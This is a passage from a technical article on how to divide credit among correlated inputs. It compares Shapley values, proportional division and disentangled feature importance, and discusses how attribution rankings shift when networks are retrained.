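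where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the unique part counts as the set with one member. The proof uses the rule that a set of inputs explains the sum of all parts involving at least one of its members. When input i enters, the explained variance grows by the parts that involve i and none of the inputs already present. So each C_S goes in full to whichever member of S enters first. In a random order every member has the same chance of being first, and on average each gets C_S / |S|.

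Applied to Battcock and Schutz's table of Bach ratings, the formula gives attack rate a score of 0.274. This is the sum of its unique part of 0.123, half of the 0.335 it shares with mode, half of the -0.018 it shares with pitch height, and a third of the -0.025 that all three cues share. Mode gets 0.517 and pitch height 0.042, and the three scores add up to the 0.833 that the cues explain together.

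The same identity appears in game theory. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes the Shapley value as an equal division of "dividends", the extra value that a group creates beyond what its smaller groups create. For two inputs, the dividend of the pair is v(1,2) - v(1) - v(2), which is -C. Input 1 therefore gets v(1) - C/2 and input 2 gets v(2) - C/2, the same scores as when the commonality is split equally. With more inputs, the individual dividends differ from the commonality parts, because dividends are calculated starting from the empty set and commonality parts starting from the full set, but equal division of either gives each input the same total.

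### The same rule under other names

Several fields arrived at this rule separately. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold published it for regression in 1980, and statisticians call their version LMG. Psychologists use general dominance, which Budescu introduced in 1993. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) confirms that general dominance coincides with the Shapley value, so the dominance weights in the earlier three-input regression are Shapley values. The suppressor's score of 0.016 in that regression is the sum of its unique part (0.034), half of each of its negative pairwise parts, and a third of the small positive part shared by all three inputs.

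Ecologists call the method hierarchical partitioning, after a 1991 paper by Chevan and Sutherland. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2022) set out its mathematical link to commonality analysis in *Generalizing hierarchical and variation partitioning in multiple regression and canonical analyses*. According to the documentation of their software, *rdacca.hp*, an input's total is its unique R² plus each shared R² divided by the number of variables that share it. The documentation calls this total the input's "independent contribution", an unfortunate name for a score that may consist mostly of shared variance. The current version of the package (Lai, 2026) uses "individual" instead.

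Engineers who study simulators call the shares Shapley effects when v(S) is the variance of the best prediction from S, linear or not. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, applies the same averaging to the accuracy of a trained network, and SHAP applies it to a single prediction.

The problem LMG was meant to fix is easy to see with two inputs. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, draw the explained variance as two overlapping circles. Some older measures count the overlap twice, unique parts leave it out, and LMG gives half to each input. They attribute the double counting to squared regression coefficients, which isn't quite right. Squared correlations count the overlap twice, but an input that a linear function ignores has a coefficient of zero, however much of the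 target it explains by itself.

### Credit for an input with no effect

The standard test of the rule is an input that the function ignores. For the earlier linear function, with coefficients of 1 and 0 and a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, the parts are U₁ = 0.36, U₂ = 0 and C = 0.64. The Shapley values are therefore 0.68 and 0.32, so the unused input gets almost a third of the credit. In general it gets rho²/2, which approaches half as the correlation approaches 1.

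Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derive this result and accept it. They also give the example of the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. Input 1 has by far the larger coefficient and variance, yet the two inputs get equal credit. They consider this reasonable, since the output can be written as a function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call credit to unused inputs "Shapley's joke" and point out that it makes the score unsuitable for finding inputs that could be removed from a simulator.

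Which view applies depends on whether the scores are meant to describe the data or the network. Marginal removal would give the unused input zero credit under the same averaging, so that input's credit comes from letting one input stand in for another, not from the averaging.

The same thing happens when SHAP explains a single prediction by conditional removal. Suppose the network computes b₁x₁. With neither input known, the prediction is the average, which is 0. Learning x₂ first moves it to rho b₁x₂, the best guess of b₁x₁. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ changes nothing. The score of the unused input is therefore

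φ₂ = ½(rho b₁x₂ - 0) + ½(b₁x₁ - b₁x₁) = ½ rho b₁x₂

and input 1 gets the rest, b₁x₁ - ½ rho b₁x₂. For a case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, with b₁ = 1 and rho = 0.8, the network outputs exactly its average. The scores are nevertheless -0.8 for input 1 and +0.8 for input 2. A reader would take this for a prediction with two strong influences pulling in opposite directions, when the only input the network uses is at its average value. These scores are consistent with the global ones: multiplying the score of input 2 by the prediction and averaging over all cases gives rho²/2 again.

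Interactions make such scores harder still to read. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the authors of *Beyond Shapley Values* calculate that input 1 gets

x₁ + ½ rho (x₁ + x₁² - x₂ - x₂² - 1) + ½ x₁x₂

so its score depends on the square of the other input, though the function contains no squares. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2 and rho = 0.8, input 1 scores -2.8. They prefer a different way of calculating what a partial set of inputs predicts, under which the score is simply x₁ + ½x₁x₂, or zero in this case. This matches the formula much better. It also depends on the formula being known, and strongly collinear data hardly determine it.

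### Copying a column

Suppose input 1 explains a variance of 1.0 and an independent input 3 explains 0.6, so input 1 ranks first. Then someone adds an exact copy of input 1 to the data, perhaps the same measurement in different units. The copy adds no information, but input 1 and its copy now each have a unique part of zero, and they share the whole 1.0. Splitting it equally gives each of them 0.5, so input 3 now ranks first.

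The copy needn't be exact or have any effect. An unused input with a correlation of 0.9 to input 1 takes 0.405 of input 1's credit, leaving it with 0.595. Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that p perfectly correlated inputs get 1/p of the credit each, so an important signal can drop off the list simply because many columns record it. Leaving out one column at a time is no better, since it gives every copy zero.

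Adding up the copies' scores restores the 1.0 in this example because input 3 was independent. If the copied input shares variance with a different input, copying it increases the copies' combined credit. Suppose home background and school resources can each explain the same piece of variance in test scores. With one measure of each, they split the credit evenly. With five nearly identical measures of home background and one of school resources, the credit is split six ways, so home background gets five sixths of it. The Coleman Report's analysts favoured home background by entering it first, and under equal division they could favour it by including more measures of it.

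Treating all measures of home background as one block prevents this, because the rule then divides the credit between two members instead of six. But someone has to decide what belongs in a block, since Shapley averaging doesn't determine that.

### Proportional division

If equal shares reward inputs that have no effect, one could divide the shared part in proportion to something else. Barry Feldman proposed such a rule for regression in 2005, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). Herin and colleagues extended it to functions of any shape as proportional marginal effects. For two inputs it gives

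φ₁ = U₁ + C × U₁ / (U₁ + U₂)

so that an input with no unique part gets no share of C. With coefficients of 1 and 0, the scores are 1 and 0 at any correlation short of 1. For a linear function of two inputs, the unique parts are proportional to the squared coefficients, and the rule divides the explained variance in that proportion.

Herin and colleagues divide the shared credit in proportion to the unique parts because an input's unique part is zero exactly when the function can be computed without that input. Dividing in proportion to what each input explains alone would also be "proportional", but with rho = 0.8 it would give the unused input 0.64 / 1.64, or 39 percent, which is even more than the Shapley value gives it.

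With more than two inputs, the rule is again an average over orders, but a weighted one. Each order removes inputs one at a time from the full set, and each removal has a total loss in explained variance up to that point. The weight of an order is 1 divided by the product of these losses, so orders whose first removals lose little explained variance count most. An input that the function does not need is always among the first removed, when removing it loses no explained variance.

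Applied to the Bach ratings, the rule widens the gap between the two main cues.

| Cue | Unique part | Shapley value | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 0.123 | 0.274 | 0.177 |
| Mode | 0.324 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| Pitch height | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.025 |

Mode gets 1.9 times as much credit as attack rate under the Shapley value and 3.6 times as much under proportional division, though both columns come from the same seven regressions.

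Herin and colleagues compared the rules on 2,000 random positions of a simulated robot arm with four segments, whose lengths and angles were strongly correlated. The output was the distance from the shoulder to the tip. The first segment's length ranked first under both rules, with 35 percent by Shapley and 48 percent by proportional division. The four angles had similar Shapley scores, between 6 and 10 percent. Proportional division raised the second angle to 15 percent, which put it in second place, ahead of the second segment's length, which fell from 18 percent to 12. Herin and colleagues value this sharper ranking but call their testing limited, and nobody knows what the correct percentages would be.

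Sharper rankings have a drawback when the unique parts are estimates. With two inputs, input 1 gets the following share of the explained variance.

Shapley: ½ + (v(1) - v(2)) / (2 v(1,2))

Proportional: ½ + (v(1) - v(2)) / (2 (U₁ + U₂))

Only the denominators differ. In the earlier example, where both inputs correlate at 0.6 with the target and at 0.9 with each other, U₁ + U₂ is a tenth of v(1,2), so proportional division magnifies any chance difference between the inputs ten times. If a sample gives v(1) = 0.37 and v(2) = 0.35, the Shapley share of input 1 is 53 percent and its proportional share is 75 percent, although the true share under both rules is 50 percent. With 100 cases, a large-sample calculation gives a standard error of about 6 percentage points for the Shapley share and about 56 for the proportional share, so a sample of this size could put the proportional share almost anywhere.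 *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) reports the same contrast for regression in general, with narrow confidence intervals for LMG and wide ones for PMVD when inputs are correlated.

Engineers with a noise-free simulator can calculate the unique parts as precisely as they like, but someone with a finite dataset can only estimate them, and the estimate for an input that does nothing will rarely be exactly zero. Cho and Joseph therefore use a two-stage method that first selects the inputs that seem to matter, then applies proportional division to those and gives the others zero. They argue that the second stage needs the proportional rule because selection alone isn't enough. For example, if y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, with a correlation of 0.9 between inputs 1 and 3, a perfect selection procedure would keep input 3 because it does have an effect. Input 3's Shapley value is 20 percent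 of the variance, while its proportional share is 0.00005 percent.

This rule also fails for copied columns. If input 1 has an exact copy, both unique parts are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Herin and colleagues extend the formula to such cases by giving each copy half. An unused input's share therefore jumps from nothing at a correlation of 0.999 with input 1 to half at a correlation of 1. Cho and Joseph exclude exact copies by assuming that only one smallest sufficient set of inputs exists.

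Proportional division changes how interactions are credited as well as how correlation is treated. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂ with independent inputs, the Shapley value gives input 1 three quarters of the variance, which is its own effect plus half of the interaction. Proportional division gives it two thirds, because the shared part is negative here and the rule subtracts more of it from input 1, which has the larger unique part.

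### Crediting independent sources

*Disentangled Feature Importance*, which Du, Roeder and Wasserman revised in June 2026, avoids dividing shared parts directly. The method replaces the correlated inputs with independent latent ones, for which credit is easier to define, and then passes the credit back. It has three steps:

1. Find latent inputs z₁, z₂ and so on that are independent of one another and stay as close as possible to the original inputs. The technique is optimal transport, which matches two distributions at the lowest total squared distance.
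2. Score each latent input by the variance in the prediction that remains when all the other latent inputs are fixed.
3. Credit each original input with a portion of every latent score, weighted by the square of how much the original input changes per unit of the latent one.

With normally distributed inputs and a linear function, this can be done by hand. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, the closest independent pair satisfies

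x₁ = 0.894z₁ + 0.447z₂

x₂ = 0.447z₁ + 0.894z₂

The squares of these weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the function is x₁, then z₁ has a score of 0.8 and z₂ has a score of 0.2. Passing these scores back to the inputs gives input 1 a credit of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and input 2 a credit of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. These credits equal the Shapley values, but this method doesn't average over input orders.

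The agreement holds for every linear function of two inputs, but usually not for three or more. Genizi published the linear version in 1993, and psychologists know it as Johnson's relative weights. Chang and Chen treat it as a fast approximation to the Shapley value, and most people have used it that way. The approximation is often close, as in the earlier three-input regression.

It can also be wrong by enough to change a ranking. Suppose the function is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and a third input, x₃, is unused but has a correlation of 0.65 with each of them. The explained variance is 2.

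| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Unique part | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Disentangled Feature Importance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Proportional division | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Input 3 is the best single predictor because it reflects both of the inputs that matter. It ranks first under the Shapley value and last under Disentangled Feature Importance, which still gives it nearly a third of the total. The explained variances are the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the rule for dividing the shared credit.

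The score measures how much predictive signal an input carries, including signal that other inputs also carry. The paper states explicitly that a high score does not mean an input is indispensable. Giving credit to an unused input is therefore intended.

### Simulations and an HIV dataset

Du and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with 2,000 cases each, repeated 100 times. They fitted random forests in every test and compared the method's scores with LOCO, Shapley values and other measures.

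In the simplest problem, the target was five times input 1 plus noise, and the nine other inputs had no effect. One of these, input 2, was correlated with input 1. At a correlation of 0.8, the formulas above give input 1 a LOCO score of 9 out of the 25 units of explained variance, while the Shapley value and the new method should both give 17 to input 1 and 8 to input 2. In the simulation, both methods gave input 1 at least 16 and input 2 a smaller positive score, consistent with the formulas. The paper counts the credit to input 2 as a success, but it would be an error by the standard of proportional division.

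When the target was the sum of two cosine curves, the paper found that Shapley values substantially underestimated the inputs' importance and that its own method came close to the correct total. Shapley values add up to the explained variance by definition, so the shortfall must come from estimating them with random forests and a limited number of sampled subsets, not from the Shapley rule itself.

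This distinction matters in another problem, where the target was again five times input 1, and input 2 was three times the square of input 1 plus noise. The two inputs are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. According to the paper, the Shapley value and the new method both detected the relevance of input 2, because it reveals the magnitude of input 1. But it doesn't reveal the sign, so the best prediction of the target from input 2 alone is always zero. Input 2 also adds nothing once input 1 is known. Its true Shapley value is therefore exactly zero, and any credit it received in the Shapley estimates was error. The new method credits input 2 by design, because input 2 varies with a latent input that matters.

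In the remaining problem, which had interactions among five inputs, the method recovered the ranking that its theory predicts, with scores slightly too low. This shows that the estimates approach the values the theory predicts, but it can't show that those are the right values to estimate.

The paper's real-data example is HIV's resistance to an antibody called VRC01. The dataset has 611 samples and 832 features of the virus's outer envelope, which biologists had sorted into 14 groups. After a correction for multiple testing, 19 of the latent inputs and 30 of the original features had significant scores. The highest-scoring groups were sites that vary together with the antibody's binding site, features of the sugar molecules attached near it, and the binding site itself. An earlier analysis of the same data, using a different measure, also found that binding and sugar attachment were central.

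The more distinctive result is that the two leading groups got most of their credit from their own latent inputs, while the binding site and two related groups drew on a common pool. Counting only each group's unique part would have treated much of that pool as redundant. The paper warns against reading the scores as causal, and the division of the pool can't be checked against a known answer here.

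The method replaces the choice of an order of entry with a choice of latent inputs. Many sets of independent variables can represent the same data, and *Disentangled Feature Importance* acknowledges that each defines a different score. With the closest independent inputs, two exact copies each get half of the credit, so an input worth 1.0 again ranks below one worth 0.6. The paper's own example of identical inputs represents both with a single latent input and gives each copy the full 1.0. This preserves the ranking, but the scores then add up to more than the variance explained. Interactions also make the total too large, whichever latent inputs are chosen. For example, when the output is the product of two independent inputs, each gets the entire variance.

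### Is equal division fair?

The argument for the Shapley value is that, as Shapley proved, it is the only rule with four properties that Owen and Prieur find very compelling. The scores add up to the total. Inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. An input that adds nothing to any set gets zero. If two problems are added together, their scores add too. For explained variance, the scores also can't be negative, because adding an input never makes the best predictor worse. The suppressor in the earlier instrument example gets 0.12, even though its shared part is -0.23.

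The third property still allows an unused input to receive credit, because an input correlated with a used one can add explained variance to a set. In the two-input example, the unused input adds 0.64 to the empty set. The property depends only on the table of explained variances, which doesn't show whether the network uses an input.

Proportional division gives up the property about adding problems, which has some practical value. If a researcher adds up explained variance over many brain regions, the Shapley values for the total are the sums of the regional Shapley values, but proportional shares generally don't add up this way. Feldman's rule also has a uniqueness theorem, however. Among rules whose scores add up to the total, it is the only one for which removing either of two inputs changes the other's score by the same ratio, while the Shapley value is the only one for which the two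 changes are the same amount. The theorems show what follows from requiring an equal ratio or an equal amount, but the choice between them is a matter of taste.

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that these properties do little to justify a score for a model's inputs. They require only that scores add up, and regard any rule that meets this requirement as one way of summarizing a long table in a short list. This seems right. If an analyst gives input 1 a fraction a of the shared part and input 2 the rest, every value of a from 0 to 1 is compatible with the same v(1), v(2) and v(1,2), so more data of the same kind could not help choose among them. Setting a to 1 corresponds to the Coleman Report's practice of letting one input enter first. Setting it to ½ averages the two orders of entry, though there may be no reason to believe either.

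Shapley described his value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players" (quoted by Herin and colleagues). For inputs, that organization is the causal structure. If input 1 affects the target only through input 2, there is reason to credit them differently than if both are symptoms of something else. Frye and colleagues have proposed averaging only over orders consistent with what is known about the causal structure. Equal division is a sensible default when nothing is known about it, but it doesn't establish how much of the shared credit each input is responsible for.

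*Beyond Shapley Values* also argues that the choice of rule matters less than the choice of v. This understates the effect of the rule when inputs are strongly correlated. In the three-input table, the unused input's credit ranges from 0 to 0.81 depending on the rule, even though v is fixed. Retraining a network many times and averaging would make v more certain but would not narrow this range.

An analyst can report the range instead. Attack rate adds between 0.105 and 0.458 to the explained variance in the Bach ratings, and mode adds between 0.324 and 0.703, depending on the order in which the inputs enter. The Shapley values of 0.274 and 0.517 lie inside these ranges. A reader who sees both the range and the Shapley value can tell how much of each score comes from the data and how much from the decision to share the credit equally.

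## Checking whether an attribution survives retraining

The ranges for the Bach ratings come from linear regressions, which give the same coefficients each time they are fitted to the same data. A neural network trained twice on the same data usually ends up with different weights (its adjustable numbers), because training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error. The two resulting networks can compute different functions that predict equally well, and their attribution scores may then differ too. Correlated inputs make large differences more likely, as a linear model can show.

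### How training splits weight between copies

Suppose two inputs are identical, each with variance 1, and the target is their shared value plus noise. A model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts as well as possible whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, whatever the individual weights are.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of the prediction error times that weight's input. Because the two inputs are identical, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.3 and -0.1, their total is 0.2. Training raises the total to 1 by adding 0.4 to each weight, so they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at -0.1 and 0.3 instead, they end at 0.3 and 0.7.

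The same thing happens in the first layer of a network. Each training step changes the two weights that connect a pair of copies to a hidden unit by the same amount, so their initial difference persists. That difference matters only when an attribution method gives the copies different values.

With final weights of 0.7 and 0.3, marginal removal and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the inputs 0.7x and 0.3x. Ordinary permutation gives scores proportional to the squared weights, here 0.98 and 0.18. This ratio of more than five to one comes entirely from the random initialization. Shapley values with conditional removal give each input 0.5x, however the weight is split between them.

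Penalties on the weights change the outcome. Weight decay adds a multiple of the squared weights to the error, which shrinks the larger weight faster and eventually makes the two weights equal. But if the multiplier is 0.01, the difference between the weights shrinks about 200 times more slowly than their total approaches its final value, so a run that stops early keeps most of its initial difference.

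A lasso penalty, a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights, is the same however a given total weight is split between exact copies of an input, as long as neither weight is negative. With near-copies, the lasso tends to put more weight on one. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the lasso minimizes half the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. If both inputs have a correlation of 0.6 with the target, each gets a weight of 0.26. If the correlations in a particular sample are 0.62 and 0.56, the first input gets a weight of 0.52 and the second gets zero. In another sample, the second input could get the weight instead.

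### Near-copies and early stopping

If the inputs aren't exact copies, the data do determine both weights, but training learns the difference between the weights slowly. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation rho, the sum of the weights approaches its best value at a rate proportional to 1 + rho, and the difference at a rate proportional to 1 - rho. Training therefore takes (1 + rho) / (1 - rho) times as long to learn the difference as the sum, which is 39 times as long when rho is 0.95.

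Suppose the best weights at that correlation are 0.8 and 0.2, and training starts from -0.1 and 0.3. When the sum of the weights has covered 99 percent of the distance to its best value, their difference has covered only 11 percent. If training stops there, the weights are about 0.35 and 0.64, which ranks the inputs in the wrong order. The error is hard to notice from accuracy alone, because the model explains 0.96 of the variance, compared with 0.98 at the best weights.

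### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of correlated inputs can't have all three of a set of desirable properties. They define the properties as follows.

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever that input has the higher score in the model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model.
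- It is complete if it decides every pair of inputs, without ties. (Some papers use "completeness" for scores that add up to the total, which is unrelated.)

The proof assumes that two retrained models score some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places one input above the other, say input 1 above input 2. Because it is stable, it does so for both models. But one of the models gives input 2 the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model, which is a contradiction.

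The model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the model with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 are such a pair. The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training method, either order is equally likely in a given run, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the retrained models.

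This argument depends more on the inputs being equally important than on their being correlated. Two uncorrelated inputs with equal effects would also swap ranks by chance, but the gap between their scores would usually be tiny. Correlation makes the gap large and can also make inputs with unequal effects swap ranks.

The theorem also doesn't account for the size of the gap between scores. Suppose the correlation rho is 0.95, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and both inputs have a value of 1. Marginal removal gives scores of 0.70 and 0.30. Shapley values with conditional removal give 0.51 and 0.49, because conditional removal multiplies the gap by 1 - rho. Swapping the weights reverses the order under both rules, but the change under conditional removal is too small to matter.

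Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to conditional scores when the inputs have equal effects. This is true of the order of the scores, but the example shows that conditional scores can avoid most of the practical problem. Their experiment on this point used the SHAP package's interventional mode, a form of marginal removal, and they caution that it isn't a definitive test.

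### Breast cancer data

The theorem shows that rankings can flip, but how often they do is an empirical question. The flip rate of two inputs is the share of pairs of retrained models whose attributions rank the two inputs in opposite orders. It is zero if every model gives the same order and about 50 percent if each order is equally likely.

Caraker and colleagues used a dataset with 30 measurements of the cell nuclei in each of 569 breast tumours. They trained 20 neural networks and 50 boosted-tree models (sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), and for each model they ranked the measurements by average absolute SHAP value. They called a pair of measurements, of which there are 435, unstable if more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority.

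SHAP scores for networks also contain sampling noise, because the software fills in removed inputs from a random set of background cases. To measure this noise, one trained network's scores were recalculated 20 times with different background cases.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs | Models or runs in the minority on perimeter and area |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network retrained | 380 (87%) | 40% |
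| Boosted trees retrained | 162 (37%) | 48% |
| Only the 50 background cases | 47 (11%) | 0% |
| Only the 200 background cases | 18 (4%) | 0% |

The last column covers the largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98. The published figures are consistent with counting the models in the minority, which gives a lower figure than the flip rate defined above. With 8 of 20 networks in the minority, 96 of the 190 pairs of networks disagree, a flip rate of 51 percent. The boosted trees have the same flip rate, so both kinds of model order perimeter and area roughly at random.

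The comparison between 87 and 37 percent is less certain. The networks' scores came from an approximate calculation and the trees' from an exact one, and there were fewer networks than tree models. Caraker and colleagues also point out that each run split the data differently into training and test cases, so the different test cases may have caused some of the changes in ranking.

They repeated the tree experiment with the same training and test cases throughout, and the share of unstable pairs fell from 37 to 23 percent. They attribute the drop to fixing the test cases, but the training cases were fixed too. The rerun's largest reported rate is 0.51. A minority can't exceed half, which suggests that they counted disagreeing pairs of models this time. That would make the 10 percent threshold easier to exceed, so the true drop may be larger. They report no such rerun for the networks, where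 some of the 87 percent is probably due to the changing splits.

Sampling noise sometimes matters more than retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately on four datasets. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, and sampling caused more on the two with about 45,000. On one of the large datasets, recalculating a single transformer network's scores with 100 new background cases changed the top input in 43 percent of comparisons. Anyone testing the effect of retraining should therefore first recalculate one network's scores, adding background cases until the scores settle.

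### A survey and a stable case

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each. Of these datasets, 71 had at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, and 52 (68 percent) had at least one unstable correlated pair. A pair counted as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models were in the minority, which corresponds to a flip rate of 27 percent or more.

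They call 68 percent a conservative figure because 20 models are too few to catch most borderline pairs. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If 5 percent of all possible retrained models would reverse a pair, a sample of 20 has a 7.5 percent chance of containing three or more of them. One such pair is enough to count the whole dataset as unstable, and with 20 independent pairs the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 percent. This may partly explain why 93 percent of the datasets with 20 or more inputs counted as unstable, against 35 percent of the smaller ones. The survey covered only boosted trees, so it doesn't show how common the problem is for networks.

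The control dataset contained 32,581 loans from the lending website Lending Club. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and two other pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 and 0.58. None of the three pairs was unstable. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history to the predictions, a gap too large for the variation between runs to reverse. Correlation alone is therefore a poor predictor of instability, and only retraining shows whether the attributions are stable in a given case.

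It remains unclear how large a gap is enough. In one of the paper's simulations, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2 have a flip rate of 48 percent, but the rate is zero in another simulation with apparently the same correlation and difference.

### Thousands of inputs and few cases

Biologists often use attribution scores to choose molecules for further study, working from datasets with far more inputs than samples. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that combine several kinds of molecular measurement. The data came from human lung cells, some infected with influenza. One dataset had 60 samples, with measurements of 4,896 proteins, 491 lipids and 138 metabolites (small molecules involved in metabolism).

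Each version of the network was trained ten times, changing only the random starting weights and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Even the metabolites with the best average ranks ranged from the top 1 percent in some runs to around the middle in others. Some metabolites that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally ranked near the top, so a biologist with a single run could easily have chosen one of these.

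Layer sizes also affected the rankings. Claborne and colleagues added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data, which changed the order of the real metabolites. Resizing the layers to match the new number of inputs kept the rankings more stable in a small network, but its predictions got worse. In a larger network, the rankings were more stable without the resizing.

The study did not measure the correlations between inputs, so it can't show how much of the instability was due to collinearity. Some dependence was unavoidable, though, because with 60 samples and thousands of proteins, each protein's measurements are almost certainly an exact weighted sum of other proteins' measurements. In a linear model, gradient descent leaves the initial weights unchanged in every direction that the samples don't constrain, just as it preserves the initial difference between the weights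 on two copies of an input.

The unstable rankings still identified useful inputs. In the harder of the two classification tasks, a random forest using only the top 10 percent of molecules did about as well as the networks did with all of them. A ranking can therefore be good enough for choosing a set of predictors but unreliable for any particular molecule. Claborne and colleagues recommend training several times and checking the spread of each molecule's ranks, which would show which molecules are important only in some runs.

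Having many cases relative to the number of inputs doesn't guarantee stable rankings either. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained models to predict from 47 inputs whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air or by surface. They trained each model 100 times, splitting the 5,964 shipments into new training and test sets each time, and compared the SHAP rankings from the first 20 runs. Two runs of one neural network typically shared between two and three of their top five inputs, while two runs of boosted trees or random forests shared between four and five.

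These rankings passed a common test of whether they describe the model. Replacing a model's top five inputs with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for five random inputs. An explanation can evidently describe each network accurately and still differ between networks.

### Averaging over retrained models

One remedy is to train many networks and average their scores. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models, M. For the two exact copies, the average marginal scores approach 0.5x each, the same as if the shared credit were divided equally.

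Caraker and colleagues calculate how many models this takes. Let Δ be the difference between two inputs' true average scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across single models. To have at most a 5 percent chance of getting the order of the averages wrong, one needs

M ≥ 2.71 σ² / Δ²

For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed. The paper reports that the flip rate for this pair fell from 45 percent with single models to 30 percent with averages of 25 and zero with averages of 50. But the averages were drawn from only 50 models, so there was only one possible average of 50, and the zero flip rate is not evidence of stability.

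If two inputs are truly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them. Their averages get closer together as models are added, but chance still decides which is higher, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error to get Z, and declare a tie if Z is below 1.96. They also state that above this threshold at most about 2.5 percent of single models would reverse the order, but their own formula implies 35 percent when Z is 1.96 with 25 models. The test is useful for deciding whether to trust the order of the averages, but the flip rate is the better measure for judging a single model's ranking.

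Simple averaging achieves most of the benefit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a companion paper on boosted trees, compares it with an elaborate procedure that trains 200 varied models and selects up to 30 that differ in which inputs they use. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, both methods had a stability score of about 0.98, where 1 is best, against 0.96 for a single model. On the breast cancer data, the elaborate procedure scored 0.93, simple averaging 0.86 and a single model 0.38. A single model with as many trees as the whole collection did worse than an ordinary one on the simulated data. Each tree in such a model corrects the previous ones, so an input favored early in training tends to stay favored.

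The companion paper also measures "accuracy", which it acknowledges means agreement with an equal split of credit among correlated inputs. A method that splits credit equally therefore scores well by definition.

Attribution scores can be stable across retraining runs and still be arbitrary. Suppose a dataset records the same quantity in two columns, using units that make the numbers in the second column twice as large. If both weights start near zero, gradient descent moves the second weight twice as fast, and each unit of that weight has twice the effect on the prediction. The second column therefore ends up with 80 percent of the contribution and the first with 20 percent. Every run produces this split, so the flip rate is zero and averaging over runs changes nothing, but the split comes from the choice of units. Rescaling both columns to the same variance would remove the imbalance.

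An average over retrained models describes the training procedure, not the model in use. If the model in use has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a one-unit recording error in the first input changes its prediction by 0.7. Anyone who traced that error using the average score of 0.5 would underestimate its effect.

In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 25 boosted-tree models assessed 10,000 loan applications with correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. Averaging the models' scores gave every applicant one stable reason. But a lender would use only one model to refuse an applicant, and the baseline method of Nair and colleagues can calculate that model's scores directly. Those scores are the right ones for explaining the refusal to the applicant, even though retraining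 might change them. A lender should not rely on them to decide whether salary or bonus generally predicts default.

One way to close the gap is to predict with the whole collection of models. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions (2021)* combines the predictions of several networks and abstains when they don't agree clearly enough. Ensembles of ten networks usually abstained on 1 to 5 percent of cases, and their attributions were more consistent than those of single networks.

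If the deployed prediction is an unweighted average of the networks' outputs, its marginal Shapley values equal the averages of the individual networks' scores, because Shapley values are linear in the model's output. This holds only for signed scores. If one network gives an input +1 for a case and another gives it -1, the input's score for the average prediction is 0, but averaging the absolute scores would give 1. Deploying the average requires running all the networks for every prediction.

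### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

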